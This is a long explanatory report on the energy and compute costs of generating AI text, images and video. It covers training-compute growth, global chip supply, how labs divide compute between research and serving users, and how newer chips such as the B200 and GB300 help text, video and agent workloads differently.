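Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact, provisionally accepted the figure of 944 Wh per video clip but reported that many readers doubted it. Masley's main objection was to how the article used it. O'Donnell and Crownhart imagine a charity runner who asks a chatbot 15 questions, makes ten attempts at an image and three at a video, and uses 2.9 kilowatt-hours in a day. Masley calculated that the three clips account for 98% of this. The article doesn't mention that, so readers could easily blame the questions. The objection holds even if the true figure is 264 Wh per clip, because video would still account for 95% of the day's total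 of about 0.8 kilowatt-hours.

### Electricity is the small part of the bill

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 415 Wh used to generate the clip with the large Wan model costs about 4 cents. Generating the clip also occupies an H100 for 1,875 seconds, or 31 minutes. Renting the chip for that long costs more than the electricity at any rate above 8 cents an hour. At an illustrative rate of $2 an hour, the rental comes to $1.04, or 25 times the cost of the electricity. If cooling and other equipment doubled the electricity use, the rental would still cost about 12 times as much as the electricity.

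Halving a chip's electricity use, at the same speed and rental price, would therefore save 2 cents on a clip that costs about a dollar, while doubling its speed for the same rent would save 50 cents. Chip speed per dollar matters much more than energy use in determining whether someone can afford to generate video.

List prices are even further from the cost of electricity. At Google's rates for its combined text and video model, a five-second clip costs 50 cents and an average chat answer of 717 tokens costs 0.65 cents. Judging by measurements of open models, electricity for the AI chips would account for less than 0.1% of the answer's price and 1 to 2% of the clip's.

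That is why the clip costs only about 80 times as much as the answer, even though the open models' energy figures differ by a factor of 1,500. Google's video model may be much more efficient than the small Wan model, its text model may be much larger than the open ones, or Google may accept a thinner margin on video, but outsiders can't tell which from a price list.

This also makes it risky to estimate energy from prices, as Carbon Trust had to do for upscaling, the step that enlarges a finished video. It divided a list price for upscaling by the price of a token, then multiplied the result by an estimate of the energy per token. This gave a range of 3.7 to 22 Wh per second of video for each million pixels in the frame. The true value could lie outside that range if the provider's margin on upscaling differs from its margin on text.

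### Per answer, per second or per finished task

An answer and a clip are odd things to compare, because the answer occupies its user for much longer. Someone reading 717 tokens aloud would take about three and a half minutes, and the small Wan clip is over in 5.4 seconds. Dividing the chip energy by the playing time gives:

| Output | Energy | Playing time | Energy per second |
|---|---|---|---|
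| Chat answer, read aloud by a person | 184 J | 215 s | 0.9 J |
| Music from Stable Audio 3 | at most 1,260 J | 380 s | at most 3.3 J |
| Clip from LTX-Video | 11,400 J | 5 s | 2,300 J |
| Clip from Wan2.1-1.3B | 284,000 J | 5.4 s | 53,000 J |

The Wan clip uses about 1,500 times as much energy as the chat answer per output, and about 60,000 times as much per second. The gap between music and text instead narrows per second, from up to seven times as much energy for the whole piece to at most four times as much. Energy per second is the relevant unit for anyone who wants to fill an evening with generated entertainment, and it is by far the least favourable to video.

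Counting energy per finished task can reverse the order, as with the agents that used more energy than a video clip. But a finished video rarely consists of a single clip. The makers of Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement for 2025 said they had generated 70,000 clips for it. Carbon Trust cites an estimate of 70 megawatt-hours for the whole project, about the yearly electricity use of seven American households. That is one kilowatt-hour per clip, suspiciously close to the disputed 944 Wh. At 90 Wh per clip, the total falls to 6.3 megawatt-hours. Even then, each second of the advertisement would have taken 105 kilowatt-hours, about 6,300 times as much as a second of raw video from the small Wan model, a gap much larger than most disagreements about the energy of a single clip.

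Making video without AI also uses energy. Carbon Trust studied a scene from a streaming series in which artists used AI to adapt the background. Conventional visual effects would have kept their workstations running for longer, and the AI version plausibly caused lower emissions for a similar result. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for the study, and Carbon Trust cautions against generalising from a single scene.

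## How fast training and inference compute have grown

The computation used to train the largest text models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Neither trend by itself reduces the computation needed to generate an answer or a clip, and larger models usually need more. But the growth determines how much AI output the world can produce. It has also been very uneven. Video takes the most computation to generate, yet developers have used far less computation to train video models than text models.

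### Estimating a training run from outside

Few developers publish how much computation they used for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the size of the model and the amount of training data, they can multiply 6 FLOP by the number of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. If they know the hardware instead, the calculation is

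**training computation = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation**

Training HPC-AI Tech's video model, described in *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), took 4,160 chip-days on Nvidia H200s. At the chip's top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The share of top speed achieved in practice, called utilisation, is much lower and usually unknown. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Applying that range gives 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Open-Sora 2.0, and 1.7 to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the image model in *Z-Image* (2025), which took 314,000 chip-hours on H800s.

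Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because estimating compute from chip-hours requires guessing how fully the chips were used, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. However, the usual formula for counting operations, 6 × parameters × training tokens, leaves out attention. This hardly matters for most text models, but attention makes up 69% of the large Wan model's computation for a five-second 720p clip. Chip-hours are therefore often the better guide for video.

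Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. It has 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, that range is about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

When a developer discloses nothing about a text model, Epoch AI infers the training computation from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known values, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Image and video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares viewers' preferences and the developers' resources. It places OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 above 10²⁵ FLOP because they outperform Movie Gen, Meta's video model, and because both companies have plenty of chips. This is weak evidence, since better data or a better design could also explain the higher quality.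 For Sora Turbo, a later version of Sora, Epoch AI gives a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so training it may have taken anywhere from a tenth to several times as much computation as training the text model GPT-4o.

### How the estimated growth rate came down

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's first analysis, in 2022, found growth of only about fourfold a year for notable models released since 2010. In a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models and 5.3-fold for those that ranked among the ten largest at release.

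Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early growth was easier because researchers before 2018 ran smaller experiments than existing hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year.

OpenAI's series also ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that spent most of its computation on simulated games. Epoch AI excluded it from the 4.2-fold estimate because it distorted the trend. In Epoch AI's newer table, AlphaGo Zero has only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation model released a year earlier. (Presumably the new figure leaves out the simulated games. By that count, AlphaGo Zero was never an outlier.)

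The compute used to train language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, from a small base. For the largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, once they had caught up with the largest models in other fields. Epoch AI still estimates fivefold annual growth for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

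Comparing two models gives a slightly lower rate. Training GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 (July 2025), the largest model in Epoch AI's table, took 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year.

The trend since then is uncertain because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Newer models also do not always use more training computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total when experiments are included.

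### Most of the growth is money

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold each year, while the computing speed a dollar of chips buys rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed yearly growth in training computation. The match is partly luck, because the 1.49 figure covers only the years since 2023. An older estimate of 1.35 gives 4.7, still within the range of four to six.

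Part of the rising cost comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Renting the same chips for 1.4 times as long costs 1.4 times as much, so longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from higher spending on the chips in use at any one time.

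| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on chips in use at one time | 2.5 | 55% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| More computing speed per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| All three multiplied | 5.2 | |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors because the factors multiply together. The two forms of higher spending together account for about three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which is more than the table does, but using its figure wouldn't change the total for spending.

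If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would increase only as fast as chips improve, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. In the median projection of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), compute instead continues to grow 4.6-fold a year, and the largest training run in 2030 would need a $200 billion cluster.

### Has video been cheaper to train?

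The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the chip-hour calculations for Z-Image and Open-Sora 2.0. The figure for Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is based on Denain and Wu's median cost estimate of $18 million. That buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the middle of their assumed ranges for chip rent and utilisation.

| Main output | Model | Released | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
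| Text | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Text | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Text | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Text | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Image | DALL-E | January 2021 | 4.7 × 10²² |
| Image | Parti | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Image | Stable Diffusion 3 | February 2024 | 5 × 10²² |
| Image | Z-Image | November 2025 | 1.7 to 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Audio | AudioGen | March 2023 | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
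| Video | NÜWA (also makes images) | November 2021 | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| Video | Movie Gen Video | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Video | Open-Sora 2.0 | March 2025 | 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Video | Hailuo 02 | 2025 | about 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Video | Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 2024 to 2025 | above 10²⁵ (speculative) |

The Wan models are missing because Epoch AI's table has no figure for them.

The fairest comparison is between two Meta models released less than three months apart, Llama 3.1 405B and Movie Gen Video. According to one Epoch AI list, the text model took 24 times as much computation to train. Another Epoch AI list puts Movie Gen "slightly under" 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the ratio about four. The lower figure for Movie Gen looks more plausible. HPC-AI Tech estimates that Movie Gen cost $1 million to $2 million to train, five to ten times as much as Open-Sora 2.0. At its assumed rent of $2 per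 chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Video models have taken less computation to train than text models, at least where published figures allow a comparison, partly because of how diffusion models learn. The large Wan model makes 100 forward passes to generate a clip. In training, a diffusion model processes a clip at one noise level at a time, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass, or about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Generating a clip therefore takes about 33 times as much computation as training once on a clip of the same size. For text, training on a passage takes three times as much computation as generating it.

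Developers can also save compute by doing most of the training on low-resolution clips. HPC-AI Tech reports that a 129-frame training clip takes 40 times as long to process at 768 pixels as at 256, although it has nine times as many pixels. The company therefore trained the model on movement at 256 pixels first, which took 63% of the chip time, and used the higher resolution only at the end.

HPC-AI Tech built Open-Sora 2.0 from Flux, an image model with 11 billion parameters that another company had already trained. The $200,000 cost excludes the cost of Flux, which helps explain how a video model could cost less than a third as much as the image model Z-Image, at just under $630,000. HPC-AI Tech's own test on 100 prompts found Open-Sora 2.0 comparable to leading video models of early 2025. *Seaweed-7B* (2025) likewise reports that a video model with 7 billion parameters matched larger ones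 trained with far more resources, though it struggled with small faces and delicate patterns.

When a model takes little computation to train but a lot to run, generation soon uses more computation than training did. Training Llama 3.1 405B took as much computation as writing 75 billion average-length answers with it. Training Movie Gen took only as much as generating about 2.5 million clips with the large Wan model. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that users of the video service Kling generate about 360 million clips a year, or 2.5 million every two and a half days.

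The computation used to train video models has probably grown faster than that used to train text models. It rose 220-fold from NÜWA to Movie Gen in less than three years, or 6.6-fold a year. With the higher estimate for Movie Gen, the rate would be nearly 13-fold a year. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and training computation for language models also grew faster than for the rest of the field while they were catching up.

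Training compute for image generators has not grown in this way. Stable Diffusion 3 took about as much compute to train in 2024 as the original Stable Diffusion did in 2022, and the newer Z-Image took less than Parti. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, it found no dedicated image or audio generators. Some growth may be hidden, because OpenAI built an image generator on top of GPT-4o, whose training compute is counted under text.

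### The supply of chips

Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy the new H100, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The count converts other chips to H100s by their top speed with 8-bit numbers. The total had tripled in a year, growing faster than quarterly sales because so few chips existed before the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will slow towards that rate.

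Installing chips takes time, so not all of these were running yet. If the delay was three to six months, 12 to 16 million were in operation. Sixteen million H100s running only the large Wan model could make about 740 million five-second clips a day, or one for every person on Earth every eleven days.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

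### Tokens grow faster than chips

Google's AI products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to figures that Coignion and colleagues cite. That 330-fold increase in two years, or 18-fold a year, means a doubling time of less than three months, far faster than any company's supply of chips has grown.

Part of the explanation is that some tokens take much more computation than others. A small model may need a tenth of the computation of a large one for each token. Agents also send the same text through a model repeatedly, and much of it comes from a cache. If Google counts all of that text each time, its total can rise much faster than the amount of computation its chips do.

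Processing Google's 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every token passed through 32 billion parameters, as in Qwen 3 32B. That is less than half of the compute used to train Grok 4. About 220,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation could do this in a month. Google's actual fleet for this work may be several times larger, because text generation often runs less efficiently and its largest models may use more parameters per token.

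### Research, training and serving users

Developers use their chips for research, training models and serving users. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into a 17-fold increase in computing power over two years. Computing power grew faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

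| Developer | Estimated capacity at the end of 2025, in H100s |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together these five had about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the total if 16 million were running. Some of the rest ran other companies' models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

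In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing to serve users. The $5 billion is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research cost to $2 billion. The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

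By 2025, OpenAI's computing spending was split roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. An earlier projection put research and development at about $9 billion, which would leave about $7 billion for serving users. If both figures are right, spending on serving users grew fourfold in a year, while spending on research and development less than doubled. Anthropic still spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

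The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of spending on research and development computing. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with that of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs' share would be higher if measured in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

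The training figures for individual models leave out most of the cost of developing them. The fivefold yearly growth covers only the final training runs, and a company can make its next model smaller while spending more on research overall.

### The share used for video and images

Epoch AI's estimates for the five large developers don't separate image and video generation from other uses. MiniMax, which sells both text and video models, is a rare case where the split can be estimated. Denain and Wu estimate that its video model Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40% of the cost of MiniMax's final training runs in 2025, although some of their other figures suggest closer to half. The Hailuo products brought in 33% of MiniMax's revenue. The two shares are not fully independent, because Denain and Wu had to estimate Hailuo 02's cost and cite the revenue to support that estimate. Their 90% range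 for the cost is $5 million to $51 million.

For video generation, Coignion and colleagues started by counting clips. They collected every public video on Sora's feed for 54 days in early 2026, 3.3 million in all, and for 90 days they followed a counter on the website of HeyGen, another video service. Scaled up to a year, the two services made about 133 million videos. Figures that six other providers had disclosed raised the total to about 6.2 billion:

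| Service | Videos per year |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 3.8 billion |
| Veo, in Google's Flow | 660 million |
| Higgsfield | 560 million |
| MiniMax | 430 million |
| Kling | 360 million |
| Vidu | 267 million |
| HeyGen (measured) | 111 million |
| Sora, public videos only (measured) | 22 million |

The upper estimate is 9.5 billion videos, to allow for services that publish no figures. The median estimate for 2026 is 7.16 billion videos, which would need 72,600 chips and 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 100 watt-hours (Wh) per video, four times the 24.4 Wh of chip energy assumed for generating one. The rest is for idle chips, cooling, storage and training.

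The 72,600 chips are less than half a percent of the 16 million H100s. This result depends heavily on the assumed 24.4 Wh per video. If each video took the 360 Wh of chip energy that the large Wan model needs for a 720p clip, and everything else grew in proportion, the share would be about 7%. The study also leaves out video editing, talking avatars and video tools inside larger creative programs. But it seems safe to say that video uses a small part of the world's AI chips, even though each clip takes a lot of computing. Grok Imagine makes more than half of the counted videos. At 24.4 Wh each, they would keep about 15,000 H100s busy around the clock, or 2.5% of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

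Coignion and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the electricity to generating videos and a third to training. The training share is less certain because they assume 20 to 40 training runs a year across the industry and scale up energy figures from a few small open models to allow for experiments and failed runs. This works out to about 8 gigawatt-hours per run, more than 100 times what the chips for Open-Sora 2.0 would have used at full power. Halving the number of runs would lower total emissions by about 17%.

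The study also projects that, in its main scenario, the number of videos will grow 12.8-fold between 2026 and 2030, while electricity use will grow 74-fold because clips become longer and sharper. Chip energy per video rises from 24.4 Wh to 214 Wh, even after improvements in chips and software. To hold emissions at their 2026 level, software would have to cut the computation per video by about 75% every year, or roughly 250-fold over the four years.

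The projection assumes that software improves by only about 10% a year, which looks pessimistic. The eight-step version of Qwen-Image makes 8 forward passes instead of 100, a more than twelvefold reduction. A similar change for video would equal more than two decades of progress at the assumed rate. That would still fall far short of the 250-fold cut needed to hold emissions level, and users may well ask for longer clips if video takes less compute to generate.

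## What better chips do for each modality

The computing speed that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. New chips don't help every kind of output equally, because text generation depends mostly on memory speed and capacity, while image and video generation depend on arithmetic speed. For years, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory, which should have helped video more than text, but video gained less in the most direct measurement so far.

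### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI calculated the 49% from chip sales. For each quarter, it added up the computing speed of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplied each chip's top speed by the number of bits in the number format, so 16-bit arithmetic counts the same as 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed. The 90% range is wide, at 36 to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

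Most of the growth came from one new generation of chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, average speed per dollar grew only 6% a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips then rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and speed per dollar grew at close to 100% a year. Older chips hardly became cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

In the last quarter of 2025, the main chips compared like this:

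| Chip | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 26% |
| GB300 (later Blackwell) | 2.33 | 53% |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.38 | 2% |
| TPU v6e (Google) | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

Google and Amazon look so good in these figures partly because they design their own chips and pay roughly what the chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. The figures leave out the margin Google charges customers who rent its chips.

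The GB300's lead over the GB200 comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists 1,080 petaFLOP per second at 4 bits for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, and 720 for the same number of GB200s. At 16 bits, the usual precision in published tests of image and video models, the two chips are equally fast and the GB300 costs more. If the table counted the GB300 at its 16-bit speed, the chip would score 1.55, below the GB200. Epoch AI's quarterly figures would then give growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, instead of 49%.

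Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found slightly slower growth, with FLOP per dollar for machine-learning chips doubling every 2.1 years, or rising 39% a year. That is within the range of the new estimate, so it isn't clear that progress has sped up. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing. That works out to 49% a year over nine years, almost exactly the new rate.

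Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. In the older report, operations per joule doubled every 3.0 years, which is growth of 26% a year. If both trends continue, electricity will gradually become a larger part of the cost of a clip, though its share is now very small.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory, but not in the latest generation

Most AI chips keep parameters and caches in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), designers have focused on making chips calculate faster, often at the expense of memory, and fetching data is increasingly the main bottleneck in AI. Researchers had predicted this bottleneck long before and called it the "memory wall".

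*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Nvidia's A100, from 2020, with the B200, which followed in late 2024. Arithmetic at 16 bits became about seven times as fast, and memory about four times as fast. Memory capacity grew least, from 80 to 180 gigabytes. Nvidia's data sheets make it possible to break this down by generation:

| Change | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory speed | Memory capacity |
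|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | none |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 times | 2.4 times | 2.25 times |
| A100 to B200 | 7.2 times | 3.9 times | 2.25 times |
| The same, per year | 55% | 35% | 20% |

A B200 could run a compute-bound job, such as generating a video, up to 7.2 times as fast as an A100, but a memory-bound job, such as generating text for a few users, only 3.9 times as fast. If nothing else changed, the ratio of chip time for a video to chip time for a text answer would fall by a factor of 1.8.

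But this whole advantage for video came with the H100. Between the H100 and the B200, memory speed grew slightly more than arithmetic speed, and memory capacity grew almost as much. For a 16-bit text model, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when the batch size exceeds roughly the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory speed. That threshold rose from about 150 on the A100 to about 295 on the H100, then fell to about 280 on the B200.

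The next chip, the GB300, mainly added memory. According to Epoch AI, a rack of GB300s has 20.7 trillion bytes of memory, up from 13.4 trillion with the GB200, but fetches data no faster. A 16-bit video model runs almost the same on both.

### The newest chip saved more energy on text than on video

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 across text, image and video models. They set three delay limits for each kind of output, then found the settings that used the least energy within each limit for each model on each chip.

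| Output | Limits on delay | B200 used less energy in | Median saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds per token | 63 of 72 comparisons | 35% | 53% more to 82% less |
| Images | 10, 30 and 60 seconds | 18 of 21 | 15% | 4% more to 23% less |
| Video | 100, 500 and 1,000 seconds | 11 of 14 | 4% | 6% more to 8% less |

If text uses 65% as much energy on the B200 as on the H100, and video uses 96% as much, the ratio of video energy to text energy grows by a factor of 0.96 ÷ 0.65, or 1.48. A clip that used 1,000 times as much energy as a text answer on the H100 would use nearly 1,500 times as much on the B200.

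The larger memory explains much of the saving for text. At 16 bits, Qwen 3 32B's parameters take up 64 gigabytes, which leaves 16 gigabytes on an H100 for all users' key-value caches and 116 on a B200. The B200 therefore has about seven times the space for caches with only 2.25 times the total memory, and each fetch of the parameters can serve a larger batch. The effect can be even larger for other models. GPT-OSS 120B can run with a batch of 3,072 on one B200, compared with 64 on one H100.

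Diffusion models gain little from this, because a single picture or clip already contains enough tokens to keep the chip busy. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium even used more energy on the B200 than on the smaller H100, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the model is too small to use the B200 fully.

Text doesn't always gain either. At the tightest limit, 50 milliseconds per token, Qwen 3 30B A3B used 53% more energy on one B200 than on two H100s. The two older chips split the work and met the limit with a batch of 128, while the B200 managed only 64. (The paper words this as the H100s using 53% less, but that would put the B200 at 113% more, outside the paper's own range.)

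The 4% energy saving for video is surprisingly small. According to the data sheets, the B200 does 16-bit arithmetic 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 1.4 times the power (1,000 watts instead of 700), so a compute-bound job should take about 37% less energy.

One likely reason is that the software did not yet make full use of the new chip. In B200 tests by Song and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Wan model took 176 seconds to generate a clip of 37,440 tokens. At the chip's power limit, that would use at most 49 Wh. Measurements by Chung and colleagues imply about 80 Wh for a slightly smaller clip from Wan2.1-14B on the same type of chip. If better software raised video's saving to the full 37%, matching text, the ratio would return to its earlier level, so the widening may be temporary.

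Energy use is also a poor guide to speed and price here. If a B200 and an H100 both ran at their power limits, and the B200 used 4% less energy per clip, it would finish a clip in about two thirds of the time. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200, which is similar to a B200, costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100, so the chip cost per clip would hardly change. There are also only 14 comparisons, and several use the same model at different delay limits.

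### Why lower precision should help video

Chung and colleagues ran all the image and video models at 16 bits, so their tests left out one of Blackwell's main improvements, faster arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. Lower precision helps most when a chip has plenty of arithmetic to do, as their text results show. The 8-bit versions of the text models used more energy than the 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. Converting numbers between formats took extra work, and the chip had too little arithmetic to do to benefit from the faster speed. With batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

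Video keeps a chip as busy as a very large batch of text does, so it should benefit from lower precision even with a single user. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 15 times as fast as an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a GB300 does 1.55 times as many operations per dollar as an H100. Switching the GB300 to 4 bits raises that to about nine times. Actual gains are smaller because some steps need higher precision.

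The new chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic could narrow the gap between video and text, but developers have to retrain a video model before it works well with 4-bit numbers. The faster arithmetic adds less for text, at least when batches are small, because text models can already store their parameters in 4 bits on older chips. The software fetches the parameters in a quarter of the time it would take at 16 bits, then converts them to 16 bits before calculating.

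### Agents gained the most

The gains from new chips have been largest for agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. The index expresses each chip's performance relative to a GB300's (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026). Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to calculate that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold. Computing speed at 8 bits grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing speed could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Epoch AI attributes the difference largely to newer chips and expects the growth to slow.

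Agents need large key-value caches, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that these can force software to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks. More memory helps directly. Fast connections between chips also help, because they let many chips share one copy of a model.

Suppose a model's parameters take up 600 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 66 gigabytes per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s that shares a single copy of the parameters has 279 gigabytes left per chip, four times as much. Each chip also has to fetch only 1/72 of the parameters in every pass, instead of 1/8, so it can spend more time fetching caches.

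Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures the combined effect with a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. It finds out how many agents a system can run at once while each still gets its first token, and every token after that, quickly enough. According to results that Wccftech reported in June 2026, the GB300 beat the H200 by a wide margin:

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
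|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

The speed requirement explains part of the factor of 41, which is too large to come from memory alone. A system that barely meets the requirement has to keep its batches very small, which wastes most of the chip, while one that meets it easily can serve many agents at once. A looser requirement would probably give a smaller ratio.

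The same caution applies to Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which Koparkar (2026) wrote for Nvidia, reports up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 and 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and "up to" refers to the most favourable case.

Results from MLCommons, an industry group that runs shared benchmarks, show that a system's speed depends heavily on how many requests it handles at once. With five simultaneous requests, a Vera Rubin system generated 161 tokens per second for each user, and the first token nearly always came within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it generated 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user got only 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first. Nexithon Technologies points out that both figures are real, but people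 tend to quote only one of them. The result of a comparison between two chips can therefore vary greatly with the number of simultaneous requests the tester chooses.

Video has no comparable source of large gains. A diffusion model doesn't get much more efficient as more users share the chip, so unless the software also improves, a new chip can't speed it up by much more than the increase in arithmetic speed.

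### Chips designed for language models

Some companies have gone further and designed chips around the needs of text. Groq's chips keep the parameters in SRAM, a very fast kind of memory on the processor itself, and use no HBM. They can fetch about 80 trillion bytes per second, ten times as many as a B200. A B200 needs 8 milliseconds to fetch the 64 gigabytes of Qwen 3 32B's parameters, so a single user can get at most 125 tokens per second. At Groq's speed, the fetch would take 0.8 milliseconds.

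The disadvantage is capacity, since each Groq chip holds only hundreds of megabytes. Even at 500 megabytes per chip, storing that model's parameters would take 128 chips, before any caches. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM and memory speeds of quadrillions of bytes per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes both designs as giving up capacity for speed.

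Groq's and Cerebras's fast-memory chips are both in commercial use. Nvidia took over much of Groq in a deal worth $20 billion, and OpenAI runs models on Cerebras hardware, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. But fast memory hardly helps compute-bound jobs such as video. If designs like these become common, text will get faster and perhaps cheaper, while the speed and cost of video will stay the same.

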